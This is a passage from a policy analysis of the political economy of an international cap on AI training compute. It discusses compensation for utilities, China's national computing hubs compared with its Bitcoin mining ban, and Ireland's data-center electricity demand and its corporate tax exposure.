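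A promise to compensate utilities would, however, encourage them to keep ordering plants during negotiations. Congress could limit this by covering only contracts signed before a fixed date. It would also have to decide whether technology companies such as Meta should pay first, because taxpayers might otherwise pay for commitments that some of the world's richest companies could afford to honor.

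### Host regions in China and Ireland

An international cap would also need support from governments elsewhere that host data centers. In 2022 China approved eight national computing hubs, several of them in less wealthy regions such as Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia. The plan was to use their land and cheap power to process data for the crowded eastern cities. These regions could lose investment under a cap, though similar losses in Sichuan didn't stop China from banning Bitcoin mining.

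AI would be harder for Beijing to give up than cryptocurrency mining was. The central government created the computing hubs, whereas it had mostly tolerated miners. The state-owned power and telecommunications companies that invested in the hubs would also have much better access to national leaders than the small dam owners who sold power to miners. Their objections would probably affect the terms China sought, such as permission to keep building for inference, more than whether it accepted a cap.

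Ireland depends on data centers more than most American states do. Data centers used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, according to its Central Statistics Office. But many of them serve cloud customers across Europe, so a cap on training runs might remove little of that demand. The grid around Dublin has been short of capacity for years, and network planners might welcome slower growth, as BC Hydro did with cryptocurrency mining. The finance ministry would have more reason to worry, because Ireland collects a large share of its corporate tax from American technology companies, whose profits could fall even if every Irish data center stayed busy.
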